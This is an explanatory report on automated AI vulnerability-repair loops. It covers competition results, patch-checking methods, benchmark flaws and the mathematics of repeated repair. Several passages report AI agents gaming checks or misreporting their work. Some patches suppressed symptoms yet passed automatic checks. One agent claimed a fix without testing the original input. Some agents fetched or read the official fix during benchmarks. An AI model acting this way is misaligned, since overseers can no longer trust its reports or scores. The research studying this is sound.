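Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability mattered more than clever techniques. Buttercup showed no activity after the third of the final's seven phases, and RoboDuck showed none after the fourth. Atlantis kept working and built most of its lead in the later phases. BugBuster found many vulnerabilities but lost most of its points for patches because of a bug in its submission system. Atlantis had faults too, and was unavailable for every task on one Java project. According to the researchers, a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

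Several of the researchers had helped to build Atlantis, the winning system, and others worked for the competition's organisers. Even so, they attribute much of Atlantis's lead to breakdowns in rival systems. Those breakdowns also make the scores a poor guide to which repair method is best, because a low score for patches may only mean that a system had stopped running.

Accuracy decided second place. RoboDuck had more points than Buttercup before penalties, but lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions and finished 8.7 behind.

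Patch accuracy ranged from 23% to 100%. Artiphishell scored 100%, but on only 11 patches, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the result partly to strict filtering and partly to which vulnerabilities the system happened to patch. FuzzingBrain and RoboDuck scored low mainly because of bursts of submissions counted as inaccurate on one or two tasks. Some of those patches may have worked, because the rules also treated a patch as inaccurate when other patches already covered the same vulnerabilities.

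Some failures came from time limits rather than a lack of ability. In the laboratory, Claude Code or MultiRetrieval could patch nine vulnerabilities that no system patched in the final. Atlantis, for example, allowed 30 minutes for each vulnerability, and building Wireshark took most of that time. Other failures began before the patching stage. Four flaws in PDFBox, a library for PDF files, went unpatched because no system had triggered them.

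#### Patches that passed every check and were wrong

The laboratory test of Claude Code and MultiRetrieval shows patch quality more clearly, because neither agent had to find vulnerabilities or keep a large system running. Each agent tried to patch every vulnerability three times. Automatic checks confirmed that the patched program compiled, that the proof of vulnerability no longer worked and that the project's tests passed. Two people then independently reviewed the patches that passed these checks.

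| Agent | Vulnerabilities patched, by automatic checks | Vulnerabilities patched, after manual review | Share that failed review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 of 63 | 33 of 63 | 38% |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 of 63 | 31 of 63 | 46% |

The automatic checks made MultiRetrieval look like the better agent, and the review reversed the order. The reviewers found several kinds of mistake:

- **A suppressed symptom.** Some vulnerabilities in PDFBox made the program loop forever. Agents added a fixed limit on the number of repetitions, which stopped the program from hanging but left the faulty loop in place.
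- **An incomplete fix.** Another PDFBox flaw let an XML file make the program fetch outside data. An agent tightened the settings of the XML reader but left out one that was essential for security.
- **Altered behaviour.** In Commons Compress, an agent had to stop an archive from writing outside its folder. Its patch also rewrote symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, so that each contained a full path instead of a relative one. Such links can break when somebody moves the extracted folder. The correct fix only had to check where the links pointed.

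These results also affect how to interpret PatchIsland's 84 plausible patches out of 92. One of its agents, MultiRetrieval, reached 84 alone in that test, and nobody reported a manual review. In the final, PatchIsland submitted 42 patches and the organisers accepted 31.

All these figures come from models available in 2025, and newer models are much stronger. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google's model scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a security benchmark, in October 2026. But stronger models may still make these mistakes. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six real vulnerabilities in 2026. Both models produced few complete fixes, and their patches had the same three problems.

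The researchers, who work for the password-manager company 1Password, made this test deliberately hard. They chose complex vulnerabilities and varied how accurate and complete the information in the prompts was. A fix counted only if it closed every known route of attack and did not wrongly change the program's behaviour. Six vulnerabilities are too few to estimate how often newer models fail in general, but enough to show that the problem remains.

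#### What the systems have found since

After the final, DARPA offered the seven teams another $1.4 million for using their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite, and had earned $830,000. Theori now sells a version of its system, and Trail of Bits has worked with the US health department to find flaws in medical devices. Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the technology, and Theori had agreements with fewer than five of them.

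The teams had to change their systems for this work because maintainers need readable reports rather than the raw data a scoring program can accept. Real projects also vary much more than the competition's carefully prepared ones.

The teams had released their code for anyone to use, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that it was largely unusable outside the original teams. Every system depended on the competition's cloud setup, which no longer existed. Atlantis, for instance, needed more than 20 virtual machines. The researchers, some of whom had worked on Atlantis, adapted its three main bug-finding parts to run on a single computer, which took one to about four days of work per part.

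They then ran the adapted system on eight open-source projects, with a limit of 24 hours and $50 of model use for each. It found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them severe. The researchers reviewed every patch by hand before sending it to the maintainers. When the results were published, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs and confirmed a fourth, but had not yet replied to the other six reports.

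## Checking a fix when no person reads it

Chin and colleagues read every patch before sending it to a project. A loop without routine human review must rely on automatic checks, and the wrong patches from the AI Cyber Challenge show that a patch can pass several of these without fixing the fault. Stronger checks take more work to set up and still miss some mistakes.

### A wrong patch and a right one

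Suppose the archive service once more has no check on file names, and decodes each name just before it writes the file. The repair agent has a single proof of vulnerability, an archive containing a file named "../../config/settings". One possible patch rejects any name that contains "../" as soon as the name arrives. A better patch works out where the file would land:

1. It decodes the name, so that "%2f" becomes a slash.
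2. It adds the name to the target folder, which gives "/srv/uploads/42/../../config/settings".
3. It resolves the path by letting each ".." cancel the folder before it and by following any links. The result is "/srv/config/settings".
4. It writes to the resolved path only if that path begins with "/srv/uploads/42/".

| File name in the archive | Where it leads | Patch that blocks "../" | Patch that checks the folder |
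|---|---|---|---|
| ../../config/settings | Outside the folder | Rejects | Rejects |
| ..%2f..%2fconfig/settings | Outside the folder | Accepts | Rejects |
| my%20photo.jpg | Inside | Accepts | Accepts |
| photos/../cover.jpg | Inside | Rejects | Accepts |

Both patches stop the original attack and accept an ordinary photo, so testing only those two names would not distinguish the patches. The encoded attack gets past the first patch. Decoding the name before the check would stop that attack, but the first patch would still reject the harmless "photos/../cover.jpg", and on Windows it would miss "..\".

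The second patch is safer because it checks the exact path that the service then uses, however the attacker spells the name. It is still easy to get wrong. Without the final slash in step 4, the service would accept a file named "../421/invoice.pdf". That name resolves to "/srv/uploads/421/invoice.pdf", which begins with "/srv/uploads/42" but is in somebody else's folder.

### The build, the failing input and the existing tests

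A successful build shows little more than that the compiler accepts the code. In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) had a Gemini Flash model write 319 patches for 64 security flaws in Java programs. About 87% of the patches compiled, but only 25% were correct. For path traversal flaws, 72% compiled and 20% fixed the flaw. The model had no tools and got no feedback, so an agent would probably do better.

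Running the original failing input again is more informative, if the agent actually runs it. *When Agents Implement Systems* (Madduru, 2026) describes an agent that had built a system for processing documents. The system split one document into 18 pieces and took 242 seconds because it processed them one at a time. The agent changed the code to process several pieces at once, timed it on a smaller document and reported that the fix worked. The fix may well have worked, but nobody timed it on the original document.

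Madduru studied a single session, so the study cannot show how often agents do this. A loop can prevent it by saving the failing input when the alarm goes off and rerunning that input in a step the agent does not control.

One successful run is also weak evidence of a fix if the failure is intermittent. If a fault crashes the program in one run out of ten, the unrepaired program still has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of completing ten runs without a crash, and it takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, ran each proof of vulnerability ten times to allow for such faults.

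The project's existing tests can reveal damage from a patch, but they usually can't confirm that it fixed the bug, because the faulty program already passed them. In Al-Maamari's study, 33 of the 319 patches passed the functional tests but left the flaw open to attack. A patch can also add a new flaw that no test covers. *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) compared fixes for more than 20,000 ordinary issues in Python projects. Static analysis found 185 new vulnerabilities in fixes by Llama 3.3, an older model, and 20 in the developers' own fixes. Running the scanners again on the changed code takes little effort and can catch some of these.

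Le and colleagues measured how much the existing tests miss. They collected 112 past security bugs from 84 projects, along with the tests that maintainers added when fixing each bug. The table shows the percentage of bugs for which each model's patch passed.

| Model | Original attack fails | Existing tests pass | Maintainers' added tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7 | 97.3 | 43.8 |
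| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8 | 94.6 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2 | 94.6 | 60.7 |

The models did almost equally well on the existing tests, and the weakest model did best. About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the original attack failed the tests the maintainers added.

A bug in the programming language PHP shows how a patch can pass existing tests and still break a valid call. PHP's `range` function lists the values between two endpoints, and it crashed on `range(9.9, [])`, where one endpoint is an empty list. The maintainers corrected the rule that decides whether to treat the endpoints as text. A more defensive patch that raised an error unless both endpoints were text would also stop the crash and pass the old tests. But it would break `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept by converting '0' to a number. Only the test that the maintainers added covers that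 call.

A live loop does not have those tests, because maintainers write them along with the fix. It needs other ways to test inputs close to the original one.

### New inputs and further fuzzing

An agent can write its own variants of the attack. For the archive service, it might encode the slashes, use backslashes or give an absolute path. But an agent that overlooked encoding in the patch could easily overlook it in the variants too. A fuzzer does not depend on the agent's understanding of the bug, although here it would need the extra rule that raises an error when a file lands outside the folder.

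In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested patches for 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. A patch had to stop every crashing input produced by two kinds of fuzzing. A targeted fuzzer started from the original crashing input, followed the same route through the program and then branched off, while an ordinary fuzzer explored more widely. In ten minutes each, the targeted fuzzer contributed a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw and the ordinary one contributed 4.

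Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original crash in 97% of tasks, but stopped every variant in only 82%. The most common mistake was adding a check close to the crash. Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later test, 41 had this problem.

Shen and colleagues give an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. Its compiler passes up to 14 arguments to a function one by one and packs 15 or more into a list. In one kind of assignment, the compiler used the wrong threshold and left 15 arguments unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated an ordinary value as a list and read the wrong memory.

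The maintainers corrected the threshold, while an agent instead added a check at the point of the crash to confirm that the value was a list. Other functions that read arguments had no such check and could still crash. Worse, if the first argument happened to be a list, it passed the check and the program silently used its contents as the full set of arguments. The resulting wrong answer is harder to notice than a crash.

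A loop can also fuzz the patched program to look for crashes the patch introduced. But surviving ten minutes of fuzzing is weak evidence that a patch is right. For AutoPatchBench, a benchmark published in April 2025, Meta asked security experts to examine 44 patches by its model Llama 4 Maverick. All 44 had stopped the original crash and survived ten minutes of fuzzing, but the experts accepted only five. The model is old and the patching tool could change only one function at a time, so newer agents should do much better. The result still shows that many wrong patches can survive fuzzing that checks only for crashes.

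### Comparing behaviour before and after

Differential testing, one of CodeMender's methods, can catch wrong answers as well as crashes. Researchers usually give the same harmless inputs to the patched program and to one that a person has repaired correctly, then compare the two. In Meta's test, this comparison rejected 32 of the 39 wrong patches and none of the five correct ones.

Meta compared values inside the program, such as function arguments. Shen and colleagues compared only what the program produced, because two correct programs can reach the same result in different ways. The table gives results for five of the 11 agents they tested, as percentages of tasks. "Behaviour preserved" means the patched program produced the right output on harmless inputs without new memory errors, and passed the project's tests.

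| Agent | Original crash stopped | All variants stopped | Behaviour preserved | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 59.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 56.8 |
| Atlantis, both models | 92.0 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 48.4 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 44.1 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 56.8 | 42.3 |

The weaker checks can rank agents wrongly. GPT-5 stopped far more of the original crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash but produced slightly fewer patches that passed every check. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

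These rates would probably be higher for ordinary bugs, because Shen and colleagues deliberately chose flaws whose correct fix lay outside the functions named in the crash report. Comparing outputs rejected 18 Codex patches that had passed every other check, and the researchers read all 18 and found them wrong. About 7% of the Codex patches that passed every check, including this one, still left part of the root cause in place.

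A live loop has no correctly repaired version to compare the patch against, so it has to use the faulty program. For the archive service, that comparison would show that blocking "../" had stopped "photos/../cover.jpg" from working. But it would miss the encoded attack, because both versions write that file to the same wrong place. It would also flag the correct patch for rejecting attacks that used to succeed. The comparison can therefore reveal damage, but the loop needs attack variants to tell whether the repair is complete.

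### A language model as judge

A model can read a patch and look for mistakes that no test input triggers, such as the missing slash in the folder check. It can misjudge the patch if it misunderstands the code, and it may also be too lenient when it reviews its own work.

In their study of six recent vulnerabilities, Mierczuk and colleagues relied on ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to write patches and then grade their own and each other's. In *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, on the blog flyingpenguin, Davi Ottenheimer cites figures from the paper showing that these grades matched the researchers' own only 65.9% of the time. For a Linux flaw called Copy Fail, 248 of 783 patches contained the same counting error, and the models caught it in 24 of those.

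The post is a polemic, and its charge of disinformation goes well beyond the evidence, but its figures are useful. The judges were at a disadvantage because their reference answer was the maintainers' first fix, which contained the same error. A direct comparison with the corrected code, without a language model, found all 248.

### Formal proof

Unlike a set of tests, a formal proof covers every input. For the archive service, the statement to prove might be:

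for every archive *a* and path *p*, if the service writes to *p* while unpacking *a*, then *p* is inside the target folder

A program called a proof checker can confirm every step of a proof, so it does not matter whether a person or a language model wrote it. Nobody could prove this statement for the patch that blocks "../", because the encoded attack is a counterexample.

However, a service that rejected every archive would also satisfy the statement, so the developer has to specify what the service must still do, such as write every file whose name leads inside the folder. A proof also depends on its assumptions about the rest of the system. For example, an archive might first create a link called "photos" that points to the configuration folder, then write a file to "photos/settings". If the proof didn't account for links, it could be valid even though the service was unsafe.

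Proof also needs a formal specification, which most projects lack, so it is most practical for a small piece of critical code with a clear rule, such as the folder check.

### The FLAWED study

FLAWED, a study by Mierczuk and colleagues, covers six vulnerabilities in software including Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. The vulnerabilities were recent enough that the models had probably not seen the fixes in training. Each official fix involved several files, functions or routes through the code.

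The researchers gave each model nine prompts per vulnerability, some containing wrong information. The models worked with a single attempt, with feedback from an automatic check, or with freedom to explore. The researchers ran each combination twenty times, producing 6,480 patches, then excluded 400 in which the agent appeared to have looked for the real fix.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), a summary that the company published in August and updated in October, gives these results for the other 6,080:

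- 26.0% fixed the vulnerability and kept the program's intended behaviour.
- 20.1% fixed it but changed other behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input.
- 53.9% left the vulnerability in place, added a new one, or both.

The researchers had expected the first figure to exceed 67%. It varied widely across the six vulnerabilities, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them. An attempt and its automatic check cost $2.11 with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude, not including the much harder work of confirming that a patch is complete.

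#### How much the instructions mattered

According to 1Password, the share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the prompt contained only correct information and fell to 15% when the prompt was wrong about the cause or the remedy. Underhill (2026), in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, gives success rates of 65.0% with correct guidance, 50.4% with none and 15.2% with wrong guidance, but these seem to include fixes that changed other behaviour. If 1Password's 15% also includes such fixes, it isn't comparable with the 31%, and the share of clean fixes with wrong guidance was below 15%.

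Wrong guidance was much worse than none, as it was for the open models that Jaiswal and colleagues tested. Underhill reports that models often followed bad instructions even when the results of running the program contradicted them.

#### Fixes that work but are fragile

More than a third of the patches that fixed a vulnerability were fragile, meaning they blocked the route to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. One of the six vulnerabilities was in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications in Java. Spring AI passed users' text to an evaluator, a component that runs short pieces of code, so an attacker could send code and have it run.

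Both models often tried to neutralise certain characters in the user's text before it reached the evaluator. This stopped the attack in the proof of vulnerability, but a different string might still get through, because the defender has to anticipate every way of writing the attack. Blocking "../" has the same weakness. The correct fix replaces the evaluator with a restricted one that cannot run dangerous commands.

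#### Replies to the study

The security company Trail of Bits published a critical review in September. According to Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, its main objections were that some prompts told agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to run tests, and that the agents used only default reasoning settings. Trail of Bits calculated that 86% of 3,067 patches blocked the supplied exploit, but stated that blocking one exploit is not a full repair.

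Trail of Bits had a stake in the matter because it worked with OpenAI on a programme to patch open-source software, and the FLAWED paper had criticised two patches from that programme. Hussain (2026), who once worked at Trail of Bits, made separate complaints in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, including that the FLAWED paper overlooked earlier research such as AutoPatchBench.

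The objection about constraints is good, and 1Password has since accepted that its choices may have limited what the tools could do. A company that used these agents seriously would let them run tests and try not to give them false information. But the judges missed most of the known errors in the Copy Fail patches, which suggests that some patches counted as clean were not. The 26% figure is therefore probably too low for a well-equipped agent and too high for the patches the study collected. There is also no human baseline to compare it with, and the maintainers' own first fix for Copy Fail was faulty.

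Anthropic replied that checks should run the code rather than inspect it, and that experts should still make the final decision for now. The results for model judges support running the code over inspecting it. But running it helps only if the inputs are varied enough, since most of the patches in PatchBench had passed when the program ran on a single attack.

#### Later results

The October update does not include the newer models that OpenAI and Anthropic have released since August. Results on other tests suggest steady improvement. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* repeated the laboratory test on the 63 vulnerabilities from the AI Cyber Challenge. The best agents of early 2026 correctly patched about 45, up from 33 for Claude Code in 2025. Of the patches that passed the automatic checks, about 80% were correct, up from about 62%.

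One in five accepted patches is still wrong, which is a lot for a loop that nobody supervises. PatchBench, published in September, included the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, and 67 of its 213 tasks were not solved by any of the 11 agents.

### Benchmarks make the same mistakes

Benchmarks grade patches with automatic checks, so a high score may only reflect weak checks. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks in SEC-bench, an older benchmark that tests each patch against a single attack. Part of that score may also come from memorized fixes. Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of agents' SEC-bench patches were nearly identical to the maintainers' historical fixes. For PatchBench, they moved each flaw into a newer version of its program and rewrote the surrounding code, and such matches almost disappeared.

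Agents can also find the answer during the test. Le and colleagues observed three cases that would have looked like skilled repairs on a leaderboard. One agent used web search to download the official fix. Another looked through the project's change history, as a human programmer might, and copied an earlier fix for a related bug. A third, in a badly configured test, read the settings file that listed the location of the correct patch.

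The information in the prompt also affects the results. When Le and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test C and C++ projects, the share of patches that stopped the attack rose from 72% to 92%. The share passing the maintainers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%, or two more bugs out of 25. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, advises buyers to ask vendors what the agent was told, whether it had internet access, and how the benchmark counted timeouts.

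Some benchmarks instead reject correct patches. In one of Le and colleagues' tests, an agent fixed a bug in the web framework Fiber and improved a test in a file that the maintainers had also changed. The grading program could not merge the two versions of the file, so it recorded a failure. *CVE-Bench* tests agents on 20 recent vulnerabilities in Python projects. According to a correction from May 2026, five of its security tests had rejected valid alternative fixes. Correcting the tests raised each model's score by 3 to 7 points.

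The same problem affected SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the best-known tests of coding agents. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). An agent trained on tests this strict could learn to copy one programmer's choices. If the tests are too lenient, it could learn to hide a bug's symptoms without fixing the bug.

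*FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), from the coding company Cognition, grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. This is closer to what a project needs, since a maintainer may reject a patch that passes every test but makes the code harder to maintain. A repair loop cannot fully apply this standard by itself, because it depends partly on one person's judgement about where the project should go.

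## When repeated repair improves code and when it damages it

An unattended loop may review the same code every night for years. Each pass can fix bugs and introduce new ones. Whether the code improves depends on how likely a pass is to fix a bug compared with adding one, and on how good the code was to begin with.

### Repair rate and damage rate

Suppose an agent reviews a large set of programs, and a share *p* of them is already correct. In one pass, it makes a share α of the incorrect programs correct (the repair rate) and a share β of the correct programs incorrect (the damage rate). The share that is correct after the pass is:

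*p*′ = *p*(1 − β) + (1 − *p*)α

The first term covers correct programs that still work, and the second covers incorrect programs that the agent repaired. Subtracting *p* from both sides gives the change:

*p*′ − *p* = (1 − *p*)α − *p*β

A pass therefore helps only if (1 − *p*)α is greater than *p*β. This condition is harder to meet when more of the programs are already correct, because a pass then has fewer programs to repair and more that it could break. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that the repair rate must be more than three times the damage rate when 75% of the programs are correct, and more than 19 times when 95% are. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, use the same condition to decide when to run another pass.

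If the rates stay constant, repeated passes bring *p* to the point where gains and losses balance. Setting (1 − *p*)α equal to *p*β and solving for *p* gives the long-run correct share:

*p*\* = α / (α + β)

The starting share affects only how long this takes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the share after *t* passes, which in this notation is:

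*p*ₜ = *p*\* + (1 − α − β)ᵗ (*p*₀ − *p*\*)

With α = 0.020 and β = 0.216, rates from an experiment described below, *p*\* is about 8.5%. This is also the break-even point, since both come from the same equation, so a pass helps only if fewer than 8.5% of the programs are already correct. If 900 out of 1,000 programs are correct, one pass repairs two of the incorrect programs and breaks 194 of the correct ones. The share of correct programs falls from 90% to 71% after one pass, 30% after five and 14% after ten.

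If a perfect checker stopped the agent from changing correct programs, β would be zero and the long-run share of correct programs would be 100% for any repair rate above zero. Yang and colleagues confirmed this by giving models such a checker.

Constant rates are a simplification. The repair rate should fall over successive rounds because the easy faults tend to be fixed first. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the older GPT-4, found that recovery depends overwhelmingly on the task. The rates also depend on what the model sees. When Reitich had a small model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28, but it broke 100 when it also received material written by a second model. Even so, the formula closely matched Yang and colleagues' results over five rounds, so it can be a useful guide to short runs.

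### Repair without a goal or test results

*If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) measured how often repair fixes buggy programs and how often it breaks correct ones, in a loop with no outside feedback. The study used 20 competitive programming problems and 40 C++ submissions to each, typically about 40 lines long. In each round, a model looked for bugs in one program and fixed what it found, and the result became the input for the next round. The model never saw test results, earlier versions or a description of what the program was for. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's hidden tests.

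The model edited programs in two ways. In single edits, it named the most important bug and replaced one passage of code. In whole-file rewrites, it returned the complete program. The table gives the rates for programs that started out correct, measured with some randomness in the model's output. The last column applies the long-run formula to these rates.

| Model | Editing method | Repair rate α | Damage rate β | Long-run correct share |
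|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Single edits | 0.020 | 0.216 | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Whole-file rewrites | 0.003 | 0.015 | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Single edits | 0.005 | 0.190 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Whole-file rewrites | 0.008 | 0.016 | 33% |

Whole-file rewrites did far less damage per round. The researchers suggest that rewriting everything lets the model keep the program's logic consistent, whereas a single edit may need a second one elsewhere to compensate.

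The rates also varied with whether the program was correct at the start. When Gemini made single edits to programs that started incorrect, its repair rate was only 0.7%. One likely reason is that runs starting from correct code include programs the model has just broken, which may be easier to repair than errors it didn't make. For programs that started incorrect, repairs outpaced damage in one of the eight combinations of model, editing method and randomness setting: when Gemini rewrote whole files with randomness off, it repaired 10.1% and damaged 7.3%.

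#### Cycles of needless fixes

With randomness off, the model always makes the same edit to the same program, so a repair loop that returns to an earlier version will repeat forever. Single edits led to more and longer cycles of this kind than whole-file rewrites did.

In one repair cycle, a program calculated the length of part of an address as `l - k + 1`. Gemini's explanation gave this same expression as the correct length, but its edit changed the code to `l - k`. In the next round, its explanation criticised `l - k + 1`, and its edit restored it. Some cycles alternated between a correct and an incorrect program, so whether the final code was correct depended on when somebody stopped the loop.

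A repair loop can stop changing the code while bugs remain. Some runs ended because the model proposed a fix that was identical to the text it replaced, or tried to replace code that was not in the file.

#### The urge to edit

Wang-Lin and colleagues also looked inside Qwen for a signal that drives these edits. They collected programs that the model confidently classified as either buggy or sound. They averaged the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction that tracks whether the model classifies code as buggy, even when that classification is wrong.

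Pushing the activations against this direction stopped the model from editing at all, so correct programs stayed correct and incorrect ones stayed incorrect. In one example, the model responded that a program printing "Hello, Word!" had no typo. Pushing the other way produced slightly more rounds of edits, but the model increasingly tried to change code that did not exist. The direction therefore controls how readily the model edits, not how well it distinguishes correct code from incorrect code. Lowering both the repair rate and the damage rate slows the decline, but the long-run share of correct programs improves only if the damage rate falls by a larger proportion.

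The researchers did not test frontier models, and the two models they used are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Their repair loop is also harsher than most real ones, because even a skilled programmer could only guess what some of the programs were supposed to do.

### What outside feedback changes

Models can make their answers worse when they try to correct them without outside feedback. Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 school maths problems correctly, but only 183 after reviewing its own answers. Reitich calculates that the review must have changed between 8 and 17 correct answers to wrong ones. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the model from revising correct answers, its score rose to 195. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, concluded that self-correction works well where reliable outside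 feedback is available.

Error messages from running the code are one such source. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested seven models on two sets of short Python problems. If a program failed its tests, the model received the error message and tried again, up to four times. All seven models improved, by 5 to 17 percentage points on the first set and 16 to 30 on the second. On the first set, they repaired about 77% of the failures caused by undefined names, but only about 45% of those where the program ran and gave a wrong answer. An error message usually identifies an undefined name, but it gives little information about why an answer is wrong.

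Arimbur's loop stopped as soon as a program passed its tests, so its rate of damage to passing programs was zero by design. The study therefore does not show how often these models would have broken working code. The same tests guided the repairs and scored them, so some of the "repaired" programs may still have been wrong.

Part of the improvement from repeated repair could come from having more attempts. Verma (2026) tested this with small models in *Try Again, Don't Look Back* by comparing repair with starting again from the original problem. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 56.6% of the problems at first. After up to eight retries, it had solved 68.8% when given its failed program and the test output, and 74.9% when it started from scratch each time. Telling the model only that its program had failed worked as well as giving it the full test output.

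Verma attributes repair's disadvantage to models staying close to their first attempt. A model that saw its failed program returned nearly the same code in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% when it started afresh. The disadvantage almost disappeared in a model with 7 billion parameters. Arimbur found a similar pattern among larger models. Fresh attempts were slightly better for the smallest of four models, while repair matched or beat them for the other three and used less text. Repair therefore seems worthwhile for capable models, although Arimbur's comparison used different randomness settings for the two methods.

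#### Fixed rules instead of self-review

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared self-review with checks that do not rely on a model's opinion. Models translated logic, planning and optimisation problems into formal specifications for a solver, a program that works out the answer. In self-review, the model looked for mistakes in its own specification and rewrote it, which broke 1,006 of 8,559 correct specifications (11.8%).

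The alternative used fixed rules and test runs of the solver to find errors. A rule might flag a specification that declares only four objects when the problem mentions five. The model then wrote a correction, and the system kept it only if a second check found fewer or less serious errors. This method broke 110 of 8,528 correct specifications, or 1.3%. It also cannot return to a version it has already replaced, because every accepted change lowers the error score.

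Self-review hurt Claude Sonnet 4.6's results when most of its first attempts were already correct. On the planning problems, it repaired 6 specifications and broke 90 over three runs. Sonnet had already solved 239 of the 242 solvable problems (errors in the benchmark made the rest impossible), so it had almost nothing to gain. On the optimisation problems, where its first attempts were right much less often, self-review repaired 131 specifications and broke 41. The solver's error messages also exposed many of the mistakes in those first attempts.

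Both the diagnosis and the rule for accepting changes mattered. Without the rule, accuracy on the logic problems fell by 5.1 points. But adding it to ordinary self-review raised accuracy by only 1.1 points on average, so such a rule cannot make up for poor diagnosis. The fixed rules can also miss a requirement the model left out if the specification still runs without errors. Since these were specifications rather than ordinary programs, the exact rates may not carry over to a code repair loop.

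### When to stop

The most valuable rule for an unattended loop is to require a reproduced failure, such as a proof of vulnerability, before any change. This lowers *p*, because nearly all the code that reaches the repair step is then incorrect. Even if 5% of the reproduced failures were false, repair would help as long as the repair rate exceeded about a nineteenth of the damage rate.

The test that reproduces a failure has to be correct. If a model writes the tests, a wrong test can trigger repair of code that already works. *ExeCRE* (2026) reduces this risk by discarding tests derived from reference programs with a reliability score below 0.95.

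A repair loop should also keep every version of the code along with its test results. If a new version matches an earlier one, the loop has entered a cycle and should stop. *CyberCorrect* (2026), a method for correcting models' answers, compares each answer with the one from two rounds before and, if they match, chooses the version with the lowest error score. It also returns to the previous version if the errors become clearly more severe. Comparing each version with all earlier ones would catch longer cycles.

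Saving earlier versions of the code matters because a model may be unable to undo its own damage. Jaiswal and colleagues had models follow wrong instructions for several rounds, then gave them five passes with test results to recover. Most of the damaged programs never recovered, and progress levelled off within two passes. Restoring the last good version would have been safer. The loop can keep earlier versions without showing them all to the model, and Verma's results suggest that a small model may do better without seeing its failed attempts.

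The number of attempts also needs a limit. In Arimbur's study, the first two of four repair rounds produced 76–95% of the total improvement. In Verma's, the first two of eight retries produced only about half, so the best limit depends on the model and on whether it starts from scratch. *CyberCorrect* stops after three rounds, which seems a reasonable default for repair. After that, the agent can try once from scratch or pass the problem to a person.

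Finally, "no fault found" has to be an acceptable answer. A nightly audit that damaged 1% of correct programs each night would break 63% of them at least once in 100 nights. Offering the answer is not enough. Wang-Lin and colleagues told models in their single-edit prompt to write "None" if there were no bugs, but the models still changed correct programs. The loop should therefore default to "no fault found" whenever the agent cannot reproduce a failure, and should not keep prompting the agent until it finds something to change.

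An agent that always gave this answer would do no damage, but it would repair nothing either. Reitich recommends recording whether each output was correct before and after every step. A team could measure both rates for its own code by running its agent on some programs with known faults and others that it has good reason to believe are correct.

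## Recording lessons so that a fault does not return

A repaired fault can come back if a programmer accidentally undoes the fix, copies the old code into a new feature, or makes the same mistake in another file. The agent therefore ends the repair loop by recording what it learned in a form that a test runner, a person or another agent can use later.

### Six forms of lesson

The table starts with the forms that are easiest to check. A runbook is a set of written instructions for dealing with a known problem.

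| Form | Who or what uses it later | How it goes stale |
|---|---|---|
| Regression test | The test runner, after every change | The program stops using the code that the test covers, so the test passes without protecting anything |
| Static rule | A scanner, on every file | Programmers adopt a library whose functions the rule does not list |
| Runbook or incident report | Engineers on call, and agents that search documents | Commands, server names and responsible teams change |
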